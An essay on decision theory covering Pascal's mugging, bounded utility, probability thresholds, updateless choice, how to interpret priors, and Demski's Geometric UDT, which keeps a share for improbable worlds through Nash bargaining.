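Yudkowsky considers giving less weight to worlds that take a lot of computation to run. This would reduce the influence of universes that simulate others, and it would also rule out 3^^^^3 simulated victims. He calls it a hack, since there is no obvious reason why explanations that require more computation should be less likely to be true. Taken seriously, it would suggest that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take much less computation than real galaxies.

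### Whether paying attracts muggers

Another objection to paying is that the news will spread. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that if unlikely threats can control someone's decisions, anyone can control that person by inventing a large enough number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, adds that the same mugger could keep coming back until the agent had nothing left.

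An updateless agent takes this into account automatically because it compares whole policies. If a policy of paying would attract 1,000 bluffers, each asking for $5, it costs $5,000 instead of $5. But if the agent gives a genuine mugger the same probability that Pascal did, one in 10 quadrillion, paying is still worthwhile when the promised gain is worth more than $5 × 10¹⁹. The agent can lose no more than everything it has, however many bluffers there are, while the gain a mugger can promise has no limit.

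The argument works when the stakes are limited, but only against muggers who turn up because of the agent's policy. It doesn't apply to lizards, who never come to Earth and whose prior weight is the same whether or not the agent obeys them.

### Limits on utility

Suppose that no policy can change the utility of any one world by more than 1. G is then at most 1, so an updateless agent never accepts a loss in the true world of more than

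v / w

where *v* now stands for the combined weight of all the worlds that gain. The limit solves the problem of convergence. It also removes the influence of very large numbers, because 3^^^^3 lives can't count for more than everything the true world has to offer. How much it protects the true world depends on the two weights.

| Weight of the true world | Combined weight of the worlds that gain | v / w | Most the agent will give up in the true world |
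|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1 | 100,000 | Everything |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | Almost everything |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 per cent of what is at stake |
| One in a million | One in a trillion | 0.000001 | A millionth of what is at stake |

A true world with a weight of one in a million appears in both the first row and the last. It is protected from rivals a million times less likely than it is, but not from more probable ones. As evidence accumulates, the ratio falls for an agent that updates, but never for an updateless one. If utility is bounded, the updating agent therefore eventually refuses all but negligible losses.

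It also matters whether the limit applies to each world separately, as it does here, where every world has the same range, or to all worlds together. With a single limit for all worlds, a small universe might account for very little of the range. If the best outcome in the true world is a millionth as good as the best outcome elsewhere, the agent would be willing to lose everything in the true world for a much smaller relative gain in the larger one.

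*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports the economist Robert Aumann's argument that utility has a limit. If it had none, then for any chance above zero, some prize would be so good that a gamble with that chance of winning it was better than a long and happy life. Aumann takes it as obvious that no prize is that good. A defender of fanaticism would reply that this assumes the conclusion.

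Limits also cause problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* asks what an immortal agent would do after reaching its limit, since every further act would be equally worthless to it. If the designers set the limit too low, the agent may stop before it has finished what they wanted, and if they set it too high, a mugger can still exploit it.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit on value makes the value of what people do here depend on what happens in places they can't affect. If the universe is already close to the limit because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, then greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty has only trivial value. Kosonen objects that a decision theory with bounded utility, combined with the view that the value of lives adds up, can recommend a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

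An agent may also be unsure whether its utility should have a limit. Its prior may include different views about what is valuable, as it did for the machine choosing between puppies and rainbows. If one of those views sets no limit and the agent simply adds up expected utilities, the worlds where that view is true can still dominate the choice.

### Penalties on large stakes

Instead of limiting utility, an agent could give less weight to worlds with higher stakes. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses Robin Hanson's argument for doing this. If one person can decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, hardly anyone is in that person's position. The probability of being that person should therefore be about one in 20 quadrillion, which offsets the number of lives at stake. Pascal makes a similar adjustment early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he says that the mugger is much less likely to repay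 20,000 livres than 100. But he later states a probability for any promise the mugger might make before he has heard the promise, which lets the mugger choose one large enough to outweigh that probability.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers how quickly the probability of a reward should fall as the reward grows. If it falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can always name a number large enough to succeed. If it falls faster, the agent may reject one request for $20 but accept 2,000 requests for a penny, although the total cost and total reward are the same. The essay therefore favors a probability inversely proportional to the reward. With infinitely many worlds, however, each would contribute about the same amount, so the total would still have no limit. The sum can converge if this penalty multiplies the simplicity weights. In the earlier example, dividing the weight of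 world *k* by its stakes of 3ᵏ makes its contribution proportional to 2⁻ᵏ.

Hanson's penalty has awkward consequences outside muggings. Action now on global warming could affect billions or trillions of future people, so the penalty implies that its chance of achieving anything is roughly one in billions or trillions. Even one in a billion is too pessimistic, according to the essay. The argument also fails if there are infinitely many people, because then everyone could have power over an enormous number of others.

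Only the product of weight and utility matters when an updateless agent compares policies. Dividing a world's weight by its stakes therefore leads to the same choices as dividing its utilities by its stakes, which gives all worlds the same range of utility. This means that penalizing weight in proportion to stakes is equivalent to limiting utility, and it still leaves the true world exposed to rivals with a higher weight.

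The two methods imply different beliefs, and here the penalty conflicts with Cromwell's rule. An agent that lowers the weights starts out nearly certain that it doesn't live in a world with very high stakes. This isn't serious for moderately high stakes, because an updater whose weight is lowered by a factor of a trillion needs only about 336 more tosses of the 70 per cent coin. But if the stakes are 3^^^3, the updater would need more tosses than anyone could ever observe, so no evidence it could collect would make a difference, even though the weight is positive.

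An updater that will see only 1,000 tosses can recover from a weight of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. If a world with that weight has stakes of 10⁵⁰, it contributes 2 × 10¹⁴ to expected utility and will outweigh almost anything else the agent cares about. A penalty can prevent this only by making the weight too small for 1,000 tosses to restore. As long as utility is unbounded, the agent can't both give every world enough weight for the evidence to restore it and prevent improbable worlds from controlling its choices.

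de Blanc's theorem implies something similar for all computable worlds at once. If computable utility has no limit and expected utilities still converge, then the prior must either give some computable world a weight of zero or contain weights so small that no program can calculate a positive lower limit for all of them.

### Rounding small probabilities to zero

The most direct solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. It openly violates Cromwell's rule. An updater, however, could apply the threshold only when choosing an act and keep the small probabilities in its beliefs. It could then start to take an ignored world into account if evidence made that world more probable. An updateless agent's weights never change, so it would ignore that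 world permanently.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes how someone could exploit the threshold. An agent that ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less agrees to a game with a twenty-sided die. It wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses everything it owns on a 20. The agent thinks it can't lose, but over twenty rolls it has a 64 per cent chance of ruin. The same game works against an agent with a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

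Beckstead and Thomas think the usual form of the rule is fatally flawed because the right choice under it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but those years could go in many ways, each with a probability below the threshold. This is an especially serious problem for an agent that assigns weights to complete worlds. Twenty tosses of a fair coin are enough to divide any world into versions that each have less than a millionth of its weight. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would ignore all of these versions, including the true one.

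Beckstead and Thomas propose an improved rule called *tail discounting*. The agent arranges a gamble's possible payoffs from worst to best and sets aside those at either end that have a combined probability below the threshold. It compares gambles by the payoffs in the middle and uses the ends only to break ties. Its choices no longer depend on how finely it describes the outcomes, but they still reject the rule as an extreme and implausible form of timidity.

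Tail discounting can also remove what little protection an improbable true world had. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand, the true world has a weight of one in a million, and a policy would cause a catastrophe there worse than anything it causes elsewhere. The catastrophe falls in the lower tail, so the agent ignores it. If the policy also gains a cent in a world with a weight of 0.1, and that gain raises the average of the middle payoffs, the agent adopts the policy however terrible the catastrophe is. An agent maximizing ordinary expected utility would reject the policy if the loss in the true world were large enough.

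## Whether giving up the true world is a mistake

An updateless agent that gives Earth a weight of one in a million and Lizard World a weight of 0.1 will throw away $99,999 on Earth to earn a dollar from lizards that don't exist. That looks like a mistake. But people who take good bets also lose sometimes, so the loss alone doesn't prove it. The argument that the agent has gone wrong has three premises:

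1. The prior was a guess about which world is real, and the agent had no evidence when it made the guess.
2. The evidence has since settled the question, and the agent knows it.
3. The agent still gives things up for the sake of worlds that don't exist.

A defender of updateless choice accepts the second premise but denies that it determines what the agent should do. The replies to the other two premises depend on what a prior weight measures.

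### Whether knowing the true world settles what to do

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes cohesive decision theory, a rule close to updateless choice. The agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility according to its initial credences (degrees of belief) and utilities. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to.

Meacham discusses a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. She gains 1/2 from the first piece, 1/4 from the second and so on, but if she takes infinitely many she loses 10, because she has to leave Eden. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so accepting always looks better. She takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 =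 −9. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself to a plan. Meacham objects that this only means she would do better in a different situation, where she could bind herself. A rule that follows the best initial plan lets her stop after finitely many pieces even if she can't.

The apple case is a good reason to follow plans, but Eve benefits from her plan in the world she is actually in, while an agent that pays Omega does not. Meacham considers the natural complaint that people should do what seems reasonable by their current credences, not their initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the complaint is circular. If it means following the best initial plan, the agent that pays is already being reasonable. But a critic can say that the second definition is circular too, so this reply gives neither side an advantage.

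In another version of the rule, the agent uses its current utilities and averages over the initial credences it thinks it may have had. Suppose an agent meets Omega after the coin lands tails, and thinks it started out either giving heads a probability of one half or being certain of tails. It pays if it thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that it started at one half, because the average weight on heads is then above 1/101. Seeing the coin doesn't change its decision, but finding out what it used to believe could make it refuse.

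### Weights as degrees of care

Whether the agent is making sacrifices for worlds that don't exist depends on what its weights mean. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four interpretations. The last column of the table adds what each would imply about a sacrifice.

| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | What a sacrifice in the agent's own world pays for |
|---|---|---|
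| Only one | Belief about which world is real | A gain that nobody receives |
| All | Belief about which world the agent is in | A real gain somewhere else |
| All, but some more than others | How real the world is | A gain that is real to some degree |
| All | How much the agent cares about the world | A real gain in a world the agent may care about more |

The third premise is therefore true only on the first interpretation. Dai finds all four interpretations arbitrary. Before the agent has observed anything, its weights should represent total ignorance, but any set of weights contains some information. A simplicity prior, for example, depends on which programming language is used to measure the length of programs. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but that leaves open what prior evolution started from. Dai leans towards the last interpretation because people are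 allowed to have arbitrary values, but admits that it may just add another hard problem to the study of values.

In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski also says that an updateless agent's probabilities feel more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each possibility. This doesn't require every possible world to exist, since an agent could care how things would have gone.

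An agent's choices depend only on weight multiplied by utility, so they can't show whether its weights are beliefs or degrees of care. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes a similar difficulty with using bets to measure probabilities. Someone who thinks hyperinflation is quite likely might still prefer a dollar if it doesn't happen to ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy very little. Matolcsi suggests using a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event, such as a happy planet appearing far away. But this fails for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, since it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. It also fails for comparing possible worlds if the agent cares more about a happy planet in one than in another.

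If weights measure care, an agent with the weights in the lizard example cares 100,000 times as much about Lizard World as about Earth, so giving up $99,999 on Earth for a dollar there is a fair trade. The agent can learn from observations which worlds its actions can affect, but not which worlds matter. On this view, a world doesn't matter more because it is the true one, so the demand to protect the true world needs another justification.

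One reason to call this a mistake is that other people may not share the agent's priorities. The people on Earth lose out even if the agent is perfectly consistent, so anyone designing an agent to help them has a reason to want different weights.

Perhaps the agent really cares about whichever world turns out to be real. Fixed weights can't express this, because the agent's concern would have to shift as it learned more. In a later essay, Demski allows an agent to refuse Omega for this reason. How the coin landed is then partly a question about what the agent values. Demski says this idea is not fully worked out.

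Dai considers an agent that cares about the other world, but less than it cares about its own. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, where the reward is $10,000, the agent should pay if it cares about the heads world more than 1 per cent as much as its own. If the reward were only $101, it would have to care roughly 99 per cent as much. An agent that cares equally about both worlds would pay in either case.

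Paying is harder to defend on the care interpretation in a variant of Demski's weekly mugging where Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin toss. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives 0 and 1 equal weight, so by its prior it should pay. But no possible world contains a different digit, so nobody receives the reward even if every possible world is real. To justify paying, the agent would have to care about what would happen if mathematics were different.

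### Whether any weights are acceptable

A reader of Dai's essay objected that if weights are only preferences, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Another participant answered that nobody chooses what to care about in this way, just as nobody decides to give everything infinite utility. If someone proved that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets and ignore the worlds where you lose? If not, you already care about those worlds too. The objector called this a good point, but had also argued that wishes have always failed, which looks like evidence that one fairly simple world is the real one.

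This answer justifies weights only if they match what a person cares about. Hardly anyone would agree, on reflection, that a dollar in Lizard World matters more than $99,999 on Earth, so it doesn't justify the weights in the lizard example. If those weights came from a general rule for covering every possibility, calling them degrees of care doesn't make the agent's sacrifice more reasonable.

### Trusting the prior

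Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) includes a dialogue with an imagined critic about whether an agent should trust its prior. The critic says that an updateless agent gives something up in its actual situation only for a good reason, because it gains more elsewhere. Demski replies that a "prior reason" is not the same as a "good reason". The two coincide if the prior is good, which people who set up decision problems usually assume.

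The critic takes the subjectivist view that an agent's prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give, so the agent has to trust it. In support, the critic cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, which argues that an agent rating possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions will tend to rate its own highest. Demski answers that this applies only to beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has more information, without knowing exactly what they are. She can think the same about her own future beliefs.

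The critic agrees but says Alice still doesn't need a new prior. She can treat Bob's beliefs as something she will observe, and her policy can specify how to respond to them. Demski points out that her prior would then have to cover every set of beliefs Bob might have, which may not be possible if his beliefs are as complex as hers. This objection is practical, so the critic can still see updateless choice as the ideal that limited agents approximate.

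Demski then asks the critic to suppose that people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build an updateless machine that follows it. The critic wants the machine to have exactly our prior. With a broader prior, it would sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, and with a prior that contained too much information, it would refuse bargains we would gladly make. But people don't know exactly what their prior is, so the machine would have to learn it. If it had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, the critic agrees that it should learn which is right instead of giving each a fixed weight of one half.

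Suppose one candidate prior gives Lizard World a weight of 0.2 and the other gives it almost none. A machine that keeps an even mixture of the two gives it about 0.1 forever, even after working out that people never took the lizards seriously. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they too are still working out which prior to use, and so they should be willing to revise it as they learn more. Meacham's second rule also lets an agent learn about its prior, but only about the credences it started with. Demski is interested in the prior the agent would endorse, which may differ from the one it started with.

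The critic also argues that an agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't, since it can foresee the bargains it will miss. Demski says there is no known proof that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless. If people can see that a broad prior causes trouble, a rational agent with such a prior might see it too and change itself.

### What would make a prior good

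It is hard to say what makes a prior worth endorsing. Accuracy is not enough, because the most accurate prior for a coin that landed tails gives tails a probability of one, and an agent with that prior refuses to pay Omega. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires some standard other than accuracy.

Matolcsi has a similar worry about treating probabilities as purely subjective. If someone says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, it seems wrong to accept this as a matter of taste, like preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla. A simplicity prior doesn't rule out this probability either, because in a programming language with Bigfoot built in, the world where he is next door has a very short program. Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference, which unlimited evidence would remove.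 Matolcsi points out that nobody has unlimited evidence. For an updateless agent with linked worlds, even unlimited evidence wouldn't remove the difference.

Dai agrees that there are problems here but considers them philosophical rather than problems of learning. Dai sees finding out what priors are and what they should contain as part of philosophy, and is not sure that priors are subjective. Dai also has no objection to an agent that pays Omega every week. Demski accepts that the philosophical problems are closely related, and expects the weekly mugging example to persuade mainly people who already share the concern.

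The disagreement affects what a solution would look like. If Dai is right, the agent needs a better prior, and once it has one, its sacrifices are justified. But philosophers have not agreed on a better prior, and an agent that starts acting before they do needs some way to correct its prior later. In either case, the lizard example counts against the prior more clearly than against the rule for choosing policies.

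### The case for making only rainbows

When values are nosy, the updateless machine makes rainbows even in puppy-world. One commenter on *Geometric UDT* defends this choice. Demski accepts the defence only if the odds describe what people value rather than their uncertainty about what they value.

The commenter then asks whether this distinction matters when both possible sets of values are nosy, meaning that people want their true values satisfied in every world, including worlds where people value something else. In that case, people would expect no benefit, by their own standards, from having the machine follow the evidence. Demski replies that they should prefer an approach they know is better by their true values, even if they don't know what those values are, and compares this to a statistician looking for a method that works whatever the true figure is.

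This example only partly supports Demski. Demski's proposed bargaining rule gives rainbow-world 100 and puppy-world 90, the same as following the evidence, while always making rainbows gives them 200 and 0. Following the evidence is therefore much better for people who turn out to love puppies, but worse for people who turn out to love rainbows. The rule guarantees both groups at least as much as an updater would give them, which is a weaker claim than being better for everyone.

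At even odds, following the evidence lowers expected utility only from 100 to 95, a small loss for the protection it gives. If puppy-world has a weight of one in a million, following the evidence lowers expected utility from about 200 to about 100. An agent that trusts that weight would be giving up about half its expected utility to protect puppy-world, which it considers almost certainly unreal.

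Another commenter thinks the machine's choice seems wrong because real people don't have fixed odds over two possible sets of values. People want to follow some good process for working out what matters, and a properly built machine would follow that process too. If people had only the odds, this commenter would be happy with updateless reasoning.

### Decision problems that match the agent's beliefs

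In the same later essay, Demski tries to say when a bad result counts against a decision theory. Demski defines a decision problem as a procedure that runs a decision rule, possibly on several situations, and returns an outcome and a utility. Some of the situations may be hypothetical, as when Omega works out what the agent would do after tails. The problem is *calibrated* for a decision rule if the probabilities it supplies to the agent match how often events happen when the rule runs.

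Suppose many agents face Omega and all give heads a weight of one half. If heads comes up half the time, those who pay gain $4,950 on average. If it comes up once in a thousand times, they lose about $90 on average, while those who refuse lose nothing. The payers use the same rule in both cases, but in the second they have the wrong probabilities. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of its situation and then blame its decision rule for the result. Meacham similarly says it is no surprise if an agent does badly when its initial credences don't match the objective chances.

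An updateless agent with the right prior follows the best policy on any problem that meets this condition. But no single updateless agent does so on every such problem, because each agent starts with one prior and different problems require different priors. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of updateless choice.

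We can't use calibration to judge whether the agent in the lizard example has a good prior, because nobody can rerun the universe to see how often Lizard World comes up. Demski also grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and that updating doesn't always fix this. Demski wants any theory that drops the assumption of calibrated beliefs to include some guarantee about how well the agent learns.

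### Getting stuck with a bad prior

Martín Soto argues that updateless agents can get stuck with bad priors and fail to cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky objects to describing such agents as refusing to learn or afraid of information. He says that learning means responding to information as one's past self would have wanted. An updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because new information doesn't turn it against its earlier plans. If it gives up something in its actual situation, it hasn't broken any principle of rational choice that it accepts.

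Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn and act on what it learns. The difficulty is deciding in advance how much its actions should depend on new information. Responding to information can help the agent, but other agents that know how it will respond may exploit it. The best compromise depends on the prior, so agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments.

In a game of chicken, for example, an agent gains 2 if it holds firm and its opponent yields, gets 0 if it yields, and loses 10 if neither yields. Suppose it thinks 90 per cent of opponents are flexible, meaning that they work out its policy in advance, yield if it would never back down, and otherwise commit to holding firm. The other 10 per cent hold firm whatever happens. Never backing down has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, while yielding to every committed opponent has an expected payoff of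 0, so the agent adopts the policy of never backing down.

If two of these agents meet, each can see that the other is committed, but neither yields, so both lose 10. Each gave the true situation a weight of only 0.1 and accepted a loss there in exchange for a gain against opponents it isn't facing. An agent that updates would yield once it saw the commitment, but flexible opponents could then exploit that agent every time.

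Another participant in the discussion was surprised that updateless agents could run into predictably bad outcomes. Soto answered that the agent's own prior doesn't predict them, since the agent follows whatever policy looks best by that prior. The world is so complex that the prior will leave a lot out. The agent could include in its prior the chance that it has overlooked something important, but Soto thinks the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever. The participant later argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updater, because it can adopt an updater's policy whenever that seems best, but the agent would still use its original prior to judge what seems best.

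## Decision rules that keep a share for improbable worlds

An updateless machine with nosy values that gives puppy-world a weight of one in a million makes only rainbows. If giving up one puppy for a rainbow is a good trade by its weights, so is giving up the next, and the machine keeps trading until puppy-world has nothing left. It could stop earlier if it valued a world's last few units far more than the rest, or if it chose its policy by a kind of bargain between its hypotheses, in which none of them gets less than an updater would have given it.

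### Dividing one resource between two worlds

Suppose an agent has one unit of a resource and must decide, before observing anything, how to divide it between the true world and a single rival. The true world has weight *w* and gets an amount *x*, the rival gets the rest, and a unit does equal good in either. If u(x) is the utility of an amount *x*, then

EU = w × u(x) + (1 − w) × u(1 − x)

When utility is proportional to the amount, each unit moved from the true world to the rival changes expected utility by the same amount. If *w* is below one half, that change is positive, so the agent moves everything.

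If each extra bit is worth less than the last, the agent stops at the point where

w × u′(x) = (1 − w) × u′(1 − x)

Here u′ is the *marginal utility*, the value of giving a little more to a world that already has a given amount. The table gives the resulting shares for a true world with a weight of one in a million.

| Utility of an amount x | Marginal utility | Share of the true world |
|---|---|---|
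| x | 1 | Nothing |
| √x | 1 / (2√x) | About one trillionth |
| ln x | 1 / x | One millionth |
| −1/x | 1 / x² | About one thousandth |
| −1/(2x²) | 1 / x³ | About 1 per cent |

In the last four rows, marginal utility is proportional to 1/xᵃ, with *a* equal to ½, 1, 2 and 3. The ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the two weights raised to the power 1/*a*. As *a* grows, the true world's share approaches one half regardless of its weight, because the agent comes to care only about whichever world has less.

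The agent still accepts a loss L in the true world whenever vG exceeds wL. But L and G are amounts of utility, and as the true world's share shrinks, each further cut of the same size lowers utility there by more. Under logarithmic utility, halving a share of one millionth lowers utility in the true world by about 0.69, or 0.69 millionths after multiplying by that world's weight of one millionth. The weighted gain in the rival world is only about 0.5 millionths, so the agent refuses the cut.

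### When a small weight gets nothing

A world with any positive weight gets a share if marginal utility rises without limit as the share approaches zero. Otherwise there is a weight below which it gets nothing. For example, suppose the true world already has a thousandth of a unit from another source, so that the utility of giving it *x* is ln(x + 0.001). Its first sliver is then worth about 1,000 times as much as the rival's last one, so it gets a share only if its weight is above about one in a thousand. With a weight of one in a million, it gets nothing beyond what it already had.

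Logarithmic utility also keeps the true world's share from depending on how much good the resource does in the rival world. Suppose each unit does 100 times as much good there. That adds the constant ln 100 to the rival's utility however the agent divides the resource, so the true world still gets one millionth. With square roots, the true world's share falls to a hundredth of what it was, and with −1/x it rises to about 1 per cent, because the rival world now needs less of the resource.

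The drawback is that logarithmic utility has no lower limit. If some world gets nothing under every policy, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent can't rank them. A being in an improbable world could also threaten to leave that world with almost nothing. But if the world has a weight of one in a million, the being would have to threaten to shrink its resources by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰ to lower the agent's expected utility by one unit.

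Curvature of this kind also doesn't help when the agent can't divide its choice. For example, the agent can't half-pay Omega, and tossing a weighted coin to decide between paying and refusing never beats the better of those two policies.

### Kelly betting and geometric averages

Gamblers know the logarithmic rule as *Kelly betting*, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. If they must stake all of it on one horse race, the share they put on each horse equals its chance of winning, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. A horse with a one-in-a-million chance gets a millionth of the money.

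The usual argument for betting this way assumes that gamblers bet many times. Wealth multiplies from one race to the next, so someone who stakes everything on the favourite is ruined the first time it loses, while the Kelly bettor's wealth almost certainly grows faster in the long run than under any other fixed strategy. This argument doesn't apply to an updateless agent, because it chooses one policy, once, and if only one world is real, its winnings can't multiply across a series of worlds. The agent needs another reason to use the logarithm, such as fairness between the possibilities.

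Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, offers a reason of that kind under the name *geometric rationality*, which also inspired the name of *Geometric UDT*. The agent uses a geometric weighted average instead of an ordinary one. It raises the utility in each world to the power of that world's weight and multiplies the results. At even odds, a policy worth 4 in one world and 1 in the other has an ordinary average of 2.5 and a geometric average of 2. A policy worth 5 in one world and 0 in the other has the same ordinary average but a geometric average of 0.

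Maximizing the geometric average is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm, but Garrabrant's agent first averages utility over its own coin tosses within each world. Suppose there are two worlds and two indivisible policies, and each policy is worth 1 in its own world and 0 in the other. The agent does best by choosing between the policies at random, giving each a probability equal to its world's weight. A world with a weight of one in a million then gets a one-in-a-million chance of having its policy chosen, rather than a millionth of the resource.

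This calculation needs a zero point. Adding 100 to all the utilities in one world makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected utility, but it can change which policy has the highest geometric average. Bargaining theory sets each party's zero point at what it would get without a deal.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In a bargaining problem, several parties can all do better with an agreement than without one, but they prefer different agreements. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In 1950, John Nash proposed that they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

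Nash's bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains, which favours even gains when the totals are equal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal that brings two parties 4 each with one that brings them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so Nash's solution is the even deal.

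Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four conditions. The outcome does not depend on the units in which each party measures utility. No other available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

The condition about units matters most for huge stakes. If all of one party's gains become a trillion times larger, the product for every agreement grows by the same factor, so the best agreement stays the same.

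### Geometric UDT

Demski published *Geometric UDT* in 2025, a year after the essay on open-minded UDT, which gave no definite rule for revising a prior. The new rule treats parts of the agent's own prior as the parties to a Nash bargain. No negotiation takes place, since a single agent does the whole calculation:

1. Split the prior into hypotheses. Each is a group of worlds with their relative weights.
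2. Work out the policy an updater would follow, and the expected utility of that policy under each hypothesis. This is the disagreement point.
3. Discard every policy that any hypothesis rates below the updater's.
4. For each remaining policy, multiply together its gains over the updater's policy under all the hypotheses, and choose the policy with the largest product.

If β is the updater's policy and EUᵢ is expected utility under hypothesis *i*, the agent maximizes

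(EU₁(π) − EU₁(β)) × (EU₂(π) − EU₂(β)) × …

The third step is standard in Nash bargaining, but Demski's formula leaves it out. A commenter on the essay pointed out that without it, the agent would choose a policy that is much worse than the updater's under both of two hypotheses. The two losses are negative numbers, so they multiply to a large positive one.

In the puppies and rainbows case with nosy values, an updater's policy gives rainbow-world 100 and puppy-world 90. Always making rainbows gives them 200 and 0, so the third step rules it out because it harms puppy-world. Always making puppies gives them 0 and 180, which harms rainbow-world. No mixture of policies improves on 100 and 90 for both worlds, so the machine follows the evidence.

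Strictly, the rule leaves a tie between the updater's policy and the policy of making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world. The second policy also gives 100 and 90, and both have a product of zero. The natural way to break the tie is to stay with the updater's policy.

This calculation does not use puppy-world's weight. Even with a weight of one in a million, puppy-world still gets 90, because an updater would give it 90 after seeing what people there love.

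### A case with gains from trade

A small change to the example makes trade between the hypotheses possible. Each world is now much better at producing what is valued in the other. In rainbow-world the machine can make 100 rainbows or 150 puppies, and in puppy-world it can make 90 puppies or 150 rainbows. Values are fully nosy, as before.

| Policy | Rainbow-world | Puppy-world | Gains over the updater | Product |
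|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Make the other world's object | 150 | 150 | 50 and 60 | 3,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 250 | 0 | 150 and −90 | Not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 240 | −100 and 150 | Not allowed |

The machine makes the other world's object, and both worlds do better than under an updater. No mixture of policies has a larger product.

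An ordinary updateless machine would make the same trade if it gave puppy-world a weight between 40 and 62.5 per cent. With a weight of one in a million, it would always make rainbows and leave puppy-world with nothing, even though a deal worth 150 to each was available.

Demski also suggests a version that raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of its weight. If puppy-world has a weight of one in a million, the best policy is a lottery with about a 60 per cent chance of the trade and a 40 per cent chance of always making rainbows. Rainbow-world gets about 190, and puppy-world gets about 90.0001. So the weight determines how the hypotheses share the gains from trade, but puppy-world can't get less than the 90 it started with.

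### Maximizing for a different prior

Since no policy dominates the chosen one, the complete class theorems imply that it has the highest expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's honest one. In the trading case, the chosen policy is best under any prior that gives puppy-world between 40 and 62.5 per cent. In the case without gains from trade, following the evidence is best only if puppy-world has a weight of exactly 10/19, and at that weight all four policies tie.

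The fair prior therefore depends on which policies are available, and may differ greatly from what the agent believes. Under the agent's actual prior weight of one in a million, making the trade lowers expected utility from about 250 to about 150. Whether the agent should accept that loss depends on how much it trusts its prior.

### Every hypothesis can block a change

An updater on Earth would not give up $99,999 to earn a dollar from the lizards, so Geometric UDT rules out this trade when Earth is a separate hypothesis, even if Earth's weight is only one in a trillion.

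But the same protection covers Lizard World, where an updater's policy already collects the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would help Earth but forfeit that reward, so the rule forbids it. An ordinary updateless agent that considers Lizard World very improbable ignores rewards there unless they are enormous. Under Geometric UDT, even a one-cent reward there is enough to stop the agent from paying, unless it can compensate Lizard World in some other way.

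Demski points out a related problem with pairs of hypotheses that value exactly opposite things. Whatever helps one harms the other, so both gains are zero under every policy the rule allows, which makes the whole product zero. Adding such a pair to the trading case turns 50 × 60 into 50 × 60 × 0 × 0, and the machine becomes indifferent between trading and not trading, even if the trade doesn't affect the new pair.

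A simple repair is to exclude from the product any hypothesis that can't gain, but still forbid harming it. That restores the trade, but it doesn't help in the extreme case where the prior is so broad that every set of values has its exact opposite, because then no policy improves on the updater's without harming some hypothesis. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, and suggests the agent might seek agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

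### How the agent splits its prior

In the first step, the agent has to decide what counts as a hypothesis. If it splits rainbow-world into two hypotheses that differ only in how an irrelevant coin lands, rainbow-world's gain enters the product twice. In the trading case, this shifts the best lottery from 150 each to 160 for rainbow-world and 135 for puppy-world, although the problem has not changed.

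Using the weights as exponents solves this, because when a hypothesis is split into two identical ones, their exponents add up to the original exponent. The same commenter worried that exponents might favour improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, since a small power of a small number is closer to 1. But measuring the gains in smaller units makes them all larger than 1 without changing which policy is best.

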